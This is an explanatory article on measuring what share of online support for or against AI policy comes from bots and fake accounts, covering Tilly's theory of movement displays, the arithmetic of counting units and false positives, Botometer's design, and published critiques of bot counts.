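# Estimating how much visible support for or against AI policy comes from automated accounts

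## What is being counted when support is counted online

Much of the public debate about AI policy produces counts. A post calling for a pause in AI development gets likes, a petition against a data center gets signatures, and a government consultation on a draft AI rule gets a few thousand replies. Journalists, officials and campaigners read these counts as signs of how many people want AI regulated or left alone.

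Some of the online activity for and against AI policy comes from software, or from people running accounts under invented names. Investigators documented such campaigns on both sides of the AI debate in 2025 and 2026. A *social bot* is a social media account that appears to be a person but uses software for some or all of its posting or reacting. *Movement size* is the number of people who support a cause, as observers infer it from visible activity. The *automated share* is the fraction of activity on one side of an issue that software produced, and it means little without a stated unit (accounts, posts, reactions or comments). Researchers use several methods to detect bots, but they disagree about whether any of them gives a reliable estimate of this share.

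### Why anyone would inflate a number

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of why movements display their size at all. Tilly (1993), in *Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances*, described a social movement as a sustained challenge to people in power through repeated public displays of numbers, commitment, unity and worthiness. Authorities tend to wave away inconvenient demands on familiar grounds: the complainers are a handful of malcontents, most people in their position disagree with them, somebody unscrupulous is manipulating them. A large, orderly crowd answers those charges, and it hints at votes in the next election. Tilly wrote the four qualities as a product:

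numbers × commitment × unity × worthiness

A movement loses its political standing if any of the four is near zero, though strength in one can make up for some weakness in another.

Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, listed the usual evidence for each quality. Neat clothing and the presence of clergy suggest worthiness, matching badges suggest unity, and turning out in bad weather suggests commitment. For numbers, the evidence is headcounts, petition signatures, messages from constituents and full streets. Much of the evidence of commitment is meant to take effort, whereas a like takes a real person about a second. Fake accounts therefore affect numbers most directly, though they can also imitate unity by repeating one slogan. The tactic can backfire by damaging worthiness, because a movement caught with invented supporters looks dishonest. Since Tilly multiplies the four qualities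 together, a loss of worthiness reduces the effect of the other three. Opponents thus have a reason to allege bots whether or not there are any, much as authorities have long disputed the size of demonstrations.

*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave 2017) tested Tilly's account on 269 elected Belgian politicians. Each politician watched two invented television reports about a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers. The reports varied the size of the crowd, from about 500 people to more than 5,000, as well as the other three qualities. The larger crowd raised the importance politicians gave the issue, their agreement with the demonstrators and their stated willingness to act by only 0.3 to 0.4 points each on scales from 0 to 10. Some of that effect may not come from size, because the voiceover also said whether turnout had beaten or missed expectations. Prior beliefs mattered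 far more. On the importance scale, the researchers' model put the most sympathetic type of politician at 9.4 and the least sympathetic at 3.0. The researchers found no sign that left and right responded differently to the crowd. They also observed that groups in the minority want politicians to think them more popular than they are.

The evidence is mixed on how much politicians rely on likes to judge public opinion. McGregor, in *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, interviewed 13 professionals from the 2016 US presidential campaigns and documented how they used social media to understand the public. *The phantom effect of social media* describes politicians as treating likes as a guide to how widely people hold an opinion. But politicians do not rate social media messages highly as a source. Walgrave and Soontjens (2023), in *How politicians learn about public opinion*, analyzed a 2018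 survey in which 775 politicians in five countries ranked eight sources by how useful they were for learning what the public wants. Direct contact with citizens averaged 6.34, traditional news media 5.71, and social media messages 3.90, slightly above opinion polls. If the politicians answered candidly, a purchased like has little influence by itself. A fake letter from a constituent, or a newspaper story about an online outcry, may have more because it reaches politicians through a channel they trust.

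The apparent size of a movement also influences the rest of the public. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* reports three online experiments in which people's impressions of the four qualities helped explain their readiness to join a movement. Bots could therefore attract real supporters, and deleting the bots afterwards would not reveal how many people would have joined without them.

Fake accounts are cheap to set up. Opening an account typically requires a code sent by text message, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell one-time use of a number to receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price over the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK, compared with $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. At the UK price, verifying 5,000 accounts, enough to match the larger Belgian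 crowd, would cost about $500. The total would be higher, since a buyer still has to run the accounts and many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another.

### Automated, inauthentic, AI-written

In November 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Technology*, the British MP Chi Onwurah complained in the House of Commons of an inbox flooded with "lobbyist spam" and "Russian and Chinese bots". Her complaint combines three questions that have separate answers: whether software operates the account, whether the account misrepresents who runs it, and whether a language model wrote the text.

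A newspaper may use software to post the headline of every story on AI regulation. The account is automated, but its profile names the newspaper and journalists wrote the headlines. A lobbying firm's employee may, without using automation or AI, write posts as a nurse worried about AI in hospitals. That account is a *sockpuppet*, an account that a person runs under a false identity. It is also an *inauthentic account*, the wider term for any account that misrepresents who runs it, with or without software.

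Here, *AI-written text* means text that a language model produced, regardless of who or what posted it. If a citizen asks a chatbot to polish a letter to her representative about AI in schools, the letter she sends is AI-written, but it is still hers. In *AI and letters to your MP*, Murphy (2025) urged readers of a British blog to do much the same for an economic cause, by putting a ready-made prompt into ChatGPT and sending their MP the result instead of copying out a template letter. Murphy saw it as a great strength that the prompt never produces identical letters. An office that used to recognize organized campaigns by their identical wording would lose that clue, even if every sender were a real constituent who meant what the letter said.

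Paid influencers are harder to classify. Suppose a company pays a popular video maker to warn that AI rules will eliminate jobs, and the video maker does not disclose the payment. Even a perfect bot detector would not flag the account, because it belongs to the person shown in the videos, but viewers are deceived about the sponsor. *Astroturfing* is a sponsor's campaign that poses as spontaneous support from ordinary people. It can use bots, sockpuppets, real people or any mixture of them, and a campaign that uses only real people adds nothing to the automated share. Organization alone does not prove astroturfing. Tilly noted that organizers of modern movements put much of their work into making their efforts look spontaneous, and people who answer an organizer's call can still believe in what they sign.

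Researchers have not always used the term "social bot" consistently. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten et al., 2017) reviewed 103 papers on social media bots. Some researchers applied the term to any account run by an algorithm, some required the account to imitate a human, and some defined social bots as adversaries. The newspaper's headline feed is a social bot under the broadest definition but not under the one used here. Two teams could therefore examine the same accounts without error and publish different totals.

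Stieglitz and colleagues proposed sorting bots by whether they imitate human behavior and, independently, by whether their purpose is malicious, benign or neutral. Imitation is the dimension that matters for measuring support, because even a benign bot that poses as a citizen adds a nonexistent person to the count. Their review also covers "cyborgs", accounts in which a person and software share the work, which do not fit a count that treats every account as either a bot or a human. A campaigner who writes her own posts about AI safety and has a program publish them each morning is, on a literal reading, partly a bot, but she is also one real supporter.

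### Accounts, posts, reactions, views, comments

A person has one opinion on whether to regulate AI but can leave any number of traces of it online. Counting accounts comes closest to counting people, but it overcounts anyone who runs several. Counting posts gives more weight to people who post more often. Likes, shares and other reactions take almost no effort. Views measure exposure, so someone who watches a video in disgust still adds to its total. One person can also submit several formal comments, which are the responses people send when a public body consults on a proposal.

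The estimated share of support that comes from bots can depend more on whether accounts, posts or views are counted than on which bot detector is used. Suppose 100 accounts post in favor of an AI bill. Three are bots that post 40 times each, and the other 97 belong to people who post twice each. Each bot post gets 5 views, and each post by a person gets 200. Bots then make up 3% of the accounts, about 38% of the posts and about 1.5% of the views.

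| Unit | From bots | From people | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3 | 97 | 3% |
| Posts | 120 | 194 | 38% |
| Views of those posts | 600 | 38,800 | 1.5% |

All three percentages are correct. A headline writer could report that bots write more than a third of the posts backing the bill, and a supporter could reply that 97% of its backers are human. (The last row gives the share of views that went to bots' posts; whether the viewers themselves were human is a further question.)

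The jump from 3% to 38% comes from the gap in posting rates. If *b* is the fraction of accounts that are bots, and a bot posts *r* times as often as a person, then

automated share of posts = *br* / (*br* + 1 − *b*)

With *b* at 0.03 and *r* at 20, the bots' share of posts is 0.6 divided by 1.57, or 38%. If the true fraction of bots were 1%, they would write 17% of the posts, and at 6% they would write 56%. An error of two or three percentage points in the fraction of bots can therefore change their estimated share of posts by about 20 percentage points.

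In practice, too, the number of fake accounts can differ widely from the amount of fake engagement on display. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes an experiment for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in which researchers bought fake engagement for 126 non-political posts on seven platforms in late 2025. Sellers delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, which the researchers traced to 30,011 accounts. On the Russian network VKontakte, about 70% of the fake engagement was still visible four weeks after the purchase, and by five weeks the network had removed 96% of the fake accounts it hosted. Bluesky removed 55% of its fake accounts and none of the engagement. On either network, a count of the remaining fake accounts would have been far lower than the number that had produced the likes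 still visible on the posts.

Prices also differ by unit. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 estimate that about ten euros buys 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. One comment therefore costs as much as 450 views, so a buyer who only wants a big number will buy views.

Removing every automated account would still leave a count of only the people who post, who are not a representative sample of the public. Walgrave and Soontjens point out that the feedback politicians get through their own feeds comes mostly from their supporters. Automated accounts are one of several sources of error in estimating a movement's size.

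### How a detector can be wrong

Many detectors give each account a *bot score*, which measures how closely the account resembles known bots. A score of 0.8 does not by itself mean an 80% chance that the account is a bot. To get a count, someone has to choose a cut-off and count every account above it as a bot.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are posting about an AI bill and 30 of them are bots. The *base rate*, the true fraction of bots in the group, is 3%. A detector flags 24 of the 30 bots, so its *sensitivity*, the fraction of bots it catches, is 80%. It correctly leaves 873 of the 970 people unflagged, so its *specificity* is 90%. The other 97 are *false positives*, people wrongly flagged as bots. The detector flags 121 accounts in total, although the group contains only 30 bots.

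Calculating those figures requires already knowing which 30 accounts were automated. Reliable knowledge of this kind, from a source other than the detector, is called *ground truth*. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had something close to it because they had paid for the fake engagement themselves. Observers of a live political argument seldom have anything comparable. Commercial bots that like non-political posts may also behave quite differently from accounts built to argue about AI.

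Researchers draw four different conclusions from this about what anyone can measure. Some hold that detectors can score individual accounts, and that counting those above a cut-off gives a usable estimate of the share that are automated. Critics of that work hold that most published bot counts consist largely of false positives. Others would count *coordination* instead of automation, meaning similarity in what accounts do, or when they do it, that independent users would be unlikely to produce. And some now hold that accounts run by language models resemble people so closely that nobody outside the platforms can count them.

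## The view that accounts can be scored and counted one by one

In May 2014 researchers at Indiana University opened BotOrNot, a free website that scored Twitter accounts for how much they resembled bots. They later renamed it Botometer. The site had answered over a million requests by early 2016, according to *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016). *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial by three of the developers, reports about 250,000 requests a day.

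The group argues that software leaves traces in an account's behavior. Someone who runs 500 accounts cannot write every post by hand, and the shortcuts show up as empty profiles, posts at all hours, or accounts that follow thousands of others but have few followers. None of these clues proves much alone, because many real people never upload a picture and some post at 4 a.m., but a thousand weak clues together can separate most bots from most people. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, conceded that human readers are better at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of bot, but held that machines are better at finding complex patterns in large amounts of data. A machine can also apply one standard to millions of accounts. Once each account has a score, researchers can report the automated share of accounts or posts and compare the two sides of a dispute.

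### From labeled accounts to a score

Botometer is a supervised classifier, meaning its developers trained it on accounts already labeled as bot or human. Varol and colleagues began with about 15,000 bots that other researchers had caught with honeypots (decoy accounts set up to attract bots) and about 16,000 verified human accounts. For each account, they downloaded up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. From this material they computed 1,150 numbers, called features, in six groups.

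| Family | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Profile | Age of the account, digits in its name, default picture |
| Friends | Popularity and language of the accounts it retweets or mentions, and of those that retweet or mention it |
| Network | How densely those retweets and mentions connect the accounts involved |
| Timing | Gaps between one tweet, retweet or mention and the next |
| Content | Words per tweet, proportions of nouns, verbs and adjectives |
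| Sentiment | Happiness or excitement of the wording, use of emoticons |

The total is so high partly because one measurement can yield several features. For example, the software calculates eight features from the gaps between an account's tweets: the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and entropy.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account posts more than 50 times a day and, if so, whether it has fewer than 20 followers. During training, an algorithm picks the questions and cut-offs that best separate the labeled bots from the labeled people. The algorithm builds each tree from a different random portion of the data, so the trees make different mistakes. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. If 83 of them classify an account as a bot, the account's bot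 score is 0.83.

The team tested the forest by repeatedly training it on four-fifths of the labeled accounts and scoring the remaining fifth. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, was 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Profile features and content features each gave an AUC above 0.9 on their own, and each of the other families gave more than 0.8. That each family works well alone is one of the better arguments for the method, since an operator who disguises one kind of clue still leaves the others.

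In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) trained random forest classifiers on one collection of accounts and tested them on another. The classifiers performed worse on kinds of bots that were missing from the training data. Bots differed between collections much more than human accounts did. Old-fashioned spammers stood out for their unusual use of adjectives, bots that praised or attacked politicians for their emotional wording, and the fake followers that vendors sell for their ratio of accounts followed to followers.

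For version 4 of Botometer, the developers therefore trained a separate forest for each type of bot, plus a general one to recognize people, and used the result from the forest with the highest confidence. They compared it with version 3 on six collections, most of which they had kept out of training. Average sensitivity doubled, from 42% to 84%. The proportion of flagged accounts that were labeled as bots rose from 52% to 64%, so more than a third were still labeled as human. The developers also quote an AUC of 0.99 for version 4, which applies to accounts resembling those in its training data.

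A bot score is not a probability, so Botometer also offers the Complete Automation Probability (CAP). In the tutorial's example, an account with a raw score of 0.96 has a CAP of 90%, meaning that 90% of accounts scoring 0.96 or higher are bots. To calculate CAP, the developers had to assume how common bots were on Twitter as a whole. Using CAP to estimate how common bots are in one particular argument, such as one over an AI bill, therefore builds a guess at the answer into the estimate.

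### Posting regularity

Suppose an account posts about a planned data center every 30 minutes. All the gaps between its posts are the same length, so their standard deviation is zero. A person might post three times over lunch and then not again until the evening, which gives two gaps of a few minutes and one of several hours.

A second measure looks at the hours of the day. If *p*ᵢ is the fraction of an account's posts that fall in hour *i*, the entropy of its posting hours is

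H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

An account that posts equally often in all 24 hours of the day has an entropy of log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits. One that spreads its posts evenly over 8 hours has 3 bits, and one that always posts in the same hour has 0 bits. People sleep, so a value near 4.58 suggests software or several people working in shifts. For the gaps between posts, however, low entropy suggests automation, because a timer produces the same few gaps repeatedly.

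Both measures need a long posting history. Eight posts can fill at most eight different hours, so an account with only eight posts cannot score above 3 bits, even if a program picked the times at random around the clock. A bot that posts rarely will therefore appear to stop posting to sleep, as a person would.

Stefano Cresci and colleagues looked at the order of an account's actions instead. Their "digital DNA" method writes an account's history as a string of letters, for instance A for an original tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. An account that tweets, retweets twice and then replies becomes ATTC. Two people are unlikely to produce the same long string by chance, so when many accounts share one, a single program may be running them all. The method is less reliable for people who only retweet, since their strings are all T's.

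DeBot, a detector from 2016, searches for accounts whose activity rises and falls together. It allows for small delays, so an operator cannot evade it just by having one account post 20 seconds after another. Neither DeBot nor digital DNA needs labeled accounts for training, which saves researchers a lot of work. Yang and colleagues objected that such unsupervised methods find only the specific behavior they were designed to find, and so cannot serve as general detectors.

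Many legitimate accounts are regular too. A newsletter on AI policy that goes out at 7 a.m. every Monday has identical gaps between posts and no entropy, and an international newsroom posts through the night. When Varol and colleagues examined their own false positives, they found people whose accounts automatically repeated posts from other apps, unusually active users, and organizations where several employees shared a login. They also found people who tweeted in more than one language, so they added a version of the classifier that ignores language.

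### The estimate for Twitter as a whole

Varol and colleagues also used their detector to estimate the fraction of Twitter accounts that were bots. Starting in October 2015, they monitored about a tenth of all public tweets for three months and selected accounts that posted in English, had at least 200 tweets in total and had sent at least 90 during those months. They scored all of the accounts that qualified, about 14 million.

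To choose a threshold, they drew 300 accounts at random from each tenth of the score range, 3,000 in all, and with four volunteers labeled them by reading their profiles and posts. Two readers of the same account agreed 75% of the time. The original classifier's AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 on these newer accounts, and recovered to 0.94 after the team added the new labels to the training data. The older honeypot bots had mostly scored around 0.9, while the newer bots clustered around 0.6. For each version of the classifier, the team chose the threshold that classified the most accounts correctly.

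The share of accounts above the threshold was 9% for the version trained only on honeypot bots and up to 15% for versions trained only on the newly labeled accounts. The published range of 9% to 15% therefore reflects differences in the bot examples used in training, not sampling error. Twitter's own estimate, in a 2014 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was 5% to 8.5% of its users.

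Varol and colleagues considered even 15% conservative, because the most sophisticated bots may have fooled the volunteers. But among the hand-labeled accounts, the detector wrongly flagged 15% of the people as well as missing 11% of the bots. Those accounts included an unusual number of hard cases, and after adjusting for that, the team put the original classifier's overall accuracy at 86%. The 14% of accounts it misclassified is about as large as the share of bots the team was trying to measure. The estimate is right only if the number of missed bots roughly equals the number of wrongly flagged people.

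### Two counts of a political public

Bessi and Ferrara made the best-known count of bots in a political argument in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016). They collected 20.7 million tweets about the election, posted by nearly 2.8 million accounts between mid-September and late October 2016. Twitter's limits on data requests kept them from scoring every account, so they ran BotOrNot on the 50,000 most active, and 7,183 scored above 0.5. From this they estimated that about 400,000 accounts, or 15% of the total, were bots and had posted about 19% of the tweets.

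Extending the result from 50,000 accounts to 2.8 million assumes that bots were as common among less active accounts as among the busiest ones. If none of the untested accounts had been a bot, the 7,183 would have made up about 0.3% of all accounts, though they would still have posted 11% of the tweets. The figure for tweets depends much less on this assumption, since the tested accounts wrote about 60% of them. In *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, Yang, Hui and Menczer (2020) found some evidence against the assumption. In tweets about the 2018 US midterms, they identified 8,092 people who had posted photos of themselves after voting. Accounts drawn at random behaved much like these voters, while accounts drawn in proportion to how much they tweeted showed more suspicious behavior. The 15% is therefore probably too high as a share of accounts, even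 if the detector made no mistakes.

Bessi and Ferrara also came close to estimating an automated share for each side. They sorted some of the scored accounts by candidate, using campaign hashtags. Ferrara (2019), in *Bots, elections, and social media*, repeated the totals, which were 590 bots among 7,112 Clinton supporters (8.3%) and 1,867 among 17,202 Trump supporters (10.9%). At least among very active accounts that used partisan hashtags, the two shares were much closer than claims of mass automated support for one candidate would suggest.

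Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) reported a far higher figure in *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, which used tweets about the Extinction Rebellion climate protests of November and December 2019. They classified 44,121 of 93,499 accounts as bots and reported the share as 48%, although it works out to 47.2%. Their full data set contained 122,130 users. The rest may be accounts with a CAP between 0.5 and 0.65, which they treated as unknown. If all of those accounts belonged to people, the bot share would be 36%.

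Li and colleagues counted an account as a bot if Botometer gave it a CAP of at least 0.65 and at least one of three models they had trained themselves also classified it as a bot. Requiring agreement should reduce false positives, but less than it would if the methods were independent, because Botometer and the three models were trained on several of the same public collections of labeled accounts. The cut-off was fairly lenient. By the Botometer developers' definition, about 35% of accounts with a CAP of 0.65 or more are people, before the other models rule any out. Li and colleagues wanted a strict threshold, but stopped at 0.65 because a higher one would have left them with too few accounts to analyze.

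Li and colleagues then repeated their analyses with cut-offs from 0.60 to 0.75. Bots accounted for 51% of retweets at 0.65 and 48% at 0.75. This is a useful check that many bot counts lack. It shows that few of the retweets came from accounts with scores near the cut-off, but not that the accounts with much higher scores were bots. Version 4 of Botometer also pushes scores toward the two ends of the scale, because it uses the result from the most confident of its random forests, so the bot share would be somewhat stable even if the classifications were wrong. The count may also have missed some bots, because the researchers gathered the tweets three years after the protests. By then Twitter had suspended some of the bots, including one that the activists ran themselves.

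In other cases, the choice of threshold changes the result. *Botometer 101* compares 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies with 2,000 about Apple shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger fraction of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a threshold of 0.7, the order reversed, because many accounts in the cryptocurrency discussions scored around 0.6, while the Apple discussion had more that scored close to 1.

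Thresholds also do not carry over between versions of the tool. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), a study of partisan bots, lowered the threshold to 0.3 because the recalibrated version 3 gave lower scores. It classified 21.1% of accounts as bots, and those accounts had posted 30.6% of the tweets.

Because of such cases, Yang and colleagues recommended comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups of accounts instead of counting the accounts above a threshold. They advised researchers who need a count to label a sample of accounts from their own data by hand and choose the threshold that works best on it. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for social scientists, said the best solution was to train a new classifier on accounts from the debate being studied. For an AI bill, that would mean labeling several hundred accounts on each side before starting the count.

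The account-level method is strongest when it compares two sides. A detector that wrongly flags one person in ten will exaggerate the number of bots among both supporters and opponents of a bill, but a large difference between them could still be real. The comparison works only if the detector makes similar mistakes on both sides. If one side includes more trade associations, newsletters and shared office accounts, it will look more automated for that reason alone.

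Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of supposed bots and did not find a single one. Botometer's developers also had an answer for such critics. Without naming anyone, Yang and colleagues complained that some critics picked small sets of accounts with many false positives and used them to dismiss the whole field. Botometer's records offer some support for its scores. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analyzed over a million checks that members of the public made between 2020 and 2023. Accounts that many people suspected had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them later. But people who explained their suspicions often cited an account's posting rate, which Botometer also measures, and Twitter suspends people as well as bots.

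### After Twitter closed free access

All of this depended on cheap data. In February 2023, Popular Science's *Twitter's latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts* reported Twitter's announcement that it would end free access to its API, which outside software uses to collect tweets. According to an opinion article in The Hill, the access that bot detectors needed would now cost up to $42,000 a month. Public checks on Botometer fell from about 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July, according to Elmas.

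The tool came back in 2024 as Botometer X, an archive of scores. They come from a lighter model that uses only profile information, applied to data the team collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, a notice from OSoMe, the Indiana observatory that runs the tool. A score looked up today therefore reflects an account's profile as it was in early 2023 at the latest, and an account opened last year to argue about AI has no archived score. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* page says that users can still calculate new scores if they get the data themselves from X (formerly Twitter) and supply it.

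Researchers still publish new detectors, but they tend to test them on old Twitter accounts. BotBR, from 2025, reported the best results so far on TwiBot-22, a 2022 collection of nearly a million labeled accounts. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested how well bots could still be detected if language models made the text of posts useless as a clue. The detector used only information that is hard to fake cheaply, such as an account's age, its numbers of followers and posts, and whether its owner ever completed the profile. A random forest with 24 such features reached an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used text. The account-history model caught 89% of the bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots.

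Those excellent scores came from an easy test. Katyal used 2,432 Twitter accounts from a collection that circulates online, 43% of them bots. Nearly half of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with about 1% of the bots. A typical human account had nearly 10,000 followers, while the median for ordinary active accounts in Elmas's Twitter sample was 154. X now sells verification, so a bot operator can buy a badge. The people who labeled the accounts had also judged them by their profiles, and the detector used much of the same information to predict those labels.

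Published scores for account-level detectors on Bluesky, Reddit and TikTok are hard to find. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) sorts Reddit's bots into types and traces how they have changed. The 2026 research on video platforms that Elmas cites looks for networks of accounts acting together rather than scoring accounts one by one.

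## The view that most published bot counts are false positives

Critics of these counts first argue that when bots are rare, a detector can flag more people than bots. Suppose 10,000 accounts post about an AI bill, 100 of them (1%) are bots, and a detector catches 80% of bots but wrongly flags 5% of people. It would flag 80 bots and 495 of the 9,900 people, so 86% of the 575 flagged accounts would be people. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would estimate that 5.75% of the accounts were automated, almost six times the true figure.

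The detector itself may be fairly accurate. On a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, roughly the mix Varol and colleagues used, only 6% of the accounts it flagged would be people. The table applies the same error rates to four groups of 10,000 accounts.

| True share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share a researcher would report | People among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
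| 0% | 0 | 500 | 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 5.75% | 86% |
| 15% | 1,200 | 425 | 16.25% | 26% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 42.5% | 6% |

A debate with no bots in it at all would still produce a headline figure of 5%.

Gallwitz and Kreil added a charge of circular reasoning. If *p* is the fraction of accounts that are bots, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes calls an account with features *x* a bot when

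*p* × P(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*) × P(*x* | human)

The best cut-off therefore depends on *p*, the number the researcher is trying to estimate. By their account, Botometer's ordinary score assumes that about half of all accounts are bots. The Complete Automation Probability assumes 15%, a figure that came from an earlier version of the same tool. They concluded that researchers can get almost any share of bots they like by moving the cut-off.

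This view goes a little too far. The choice of *p* hardly matters if bots and people get very different scores, and someone who knows the detector's error rates for the accounts in question can correct the count. But finding those error rates requires checking accounts by hand, which is also how the critics got their best evidence.

### Reading the flagged accounts

In 2019 Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil asked them for examples and say they received no credible ones. So they repeated the analysis in May 2019, using Botometer with the same cut-off of 0.76. This time it flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 51.8%, and at the more common cut-off of 0.5 it flagged 67%.

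They sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and examined the resulting 109 for odd timing, posting software and signs of automation in conversations. They found no social bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. Many others had been inactive for months or years.

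Gallwitz and Kreil therefore said the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers was zero. A sample of 109 is too small to establish that. If nearly 3% of the flagged accounts (about 7,000) had been bots, a sample of that size would still have had a 5% chance of including none of them. The sample does rule out that most of the 270,572 flagged accounts were bots.

Their other audit used a list that Adam Dunn and colleagues had shared from a study of tweets about vaccines. Dunn's team had scored 5.1 million accounts and counted 197,971 of them, or 3.9%, as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled every 1,500th of those bots, for a total of 132 accounts, 11 of which no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the remaining 121 were run by people without any automation. Many were doctors or public health researchers posting under their real names. The other five used automation for purposes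 such as listing Dutch research jobs or sharing articles about pit bulls, and none was spreading criticism of vaccines.

The two known skeptics, who could have been biased toward judging accounts to be human, also cite checks by researchers who had set out to use Botometer for its normal purpose. A team studying arguments over masks labeled 500 randomly chosen users by hand and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29 of them. A team studying opinions on vaccines checked the 68 accounts that Botometer had flagged among 675 and found one bot. Together, the teams found one bot among 97 flagged accounts.

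### Scores that change with the day, the language and the tool

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that should have been easy to classify, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that were mostly self-declared, and accounts that Botometer's own developers had labeled. A script requested each account's score daily for three months in 2019.

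To imitate Twitter as a whole, they resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. At the cut-off of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. With German politicians as the only humans in the sample, people made up 76% of the flagged accounts. Botometer was much worse at distinguishing German politicians from bots (an AUC of 0.77) than at distinguishing American politicians from bots (0.93), although both tests used largely the same English-language bots.

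The critics' slogan is too simple, because a bot count can include many false positives and still be too low. In the full sample, Botometer would have flagged about 5% of accounts when the true share of bots was 15%, and two in five of the flagged accounts would have been people. If bots had made up only 1% of accounts, the same error rates would have produced a count of about 2.6%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts would have been people.

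The scores also changed over the three months, crossing 0.76 at least once for 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians. A study that collected its scores in a single week could therefore be hard to replicate a month later, even with the same accounts.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advised against comparing whole distributions of scores, an approach that Yang and colleagues later recommended. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, sets with the same proportion of bots had distributions of different shapes, and so did sets that contained only people. The distributions for supporters and opponents of an AI bill could therefore differ in shape even if both groups had the same number of bots.

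The choice of detection tool can affect a bot count as much as the choice of day. Martini and colleagues compared three public tools in 2021 and found significant disagreement among their predictions, according to *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023). *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) compared Botometer with another classifier, Bot Sentinel, on 2,661 accounts. Botometer classified 25.3% of them as bots and Bot Sentinel 26.5%, which the paper treated as high agreement about the share.

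The two tools agreed on only 61.9% of individual accounts, though. If each had picked its quarter of the accounts at random, they would have agreed on 61.6%. Each tool flagged roughly 700 accounts, but they had only about 180 in common. Bot Sentinel looks for trolls and other "inappropriate" accounts as well as bots, so this is not a clean test of Botometer. It does show that two detectors can report nearly the same share without confirming each other's results.

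### Why detectors do so well in tests

If detectors fail this badly in use, their near-perfect scores in published tests need explaining. Hays and colleagues at MIT looked for the explanation in the datasets of labeled accounts that researchers use to train and test detectors. They replaced the complex classifiers with decision trees at most four questions deep, simple enough to read at a glance.

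In one of the most widely used collections of labeled accounts, from 2017, a single yes-or-no question was enough to classify 98% of accounts correctly. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts had come from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose software had replied to people tweeting about earthquakes. In another collection, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best published detector. That collection's creators had automatically labeled verified accounts as human.

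A detector can learn such quirks while learning little about bots. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on nine of ten collections and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for different collections. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 55% on the collection with the verified accounts and between 52% and 57% on five others. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was higher, at 77% to 84%, on three collections that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

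These forests used at most four features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, because the collections had few others in common. Botometer uses over a thousand, so the result does not give Botometer's error rate. Botometer uses a separate forest for each type of bot, but this may not solve the problem, because Hays and colleagues found that simple rules could tell which collection a bot came from even among bots of one type. A detector trained on known spammers may therefore have learned only how a few research teams collected them.

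The human labels may also be politically biased. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot when they disagree with its opinions. Volunteers who favor AI regulation might label too many of its opponents as bots, and a classifier trained on their labels would repeat the bias.

### The reply from the people who build detectors

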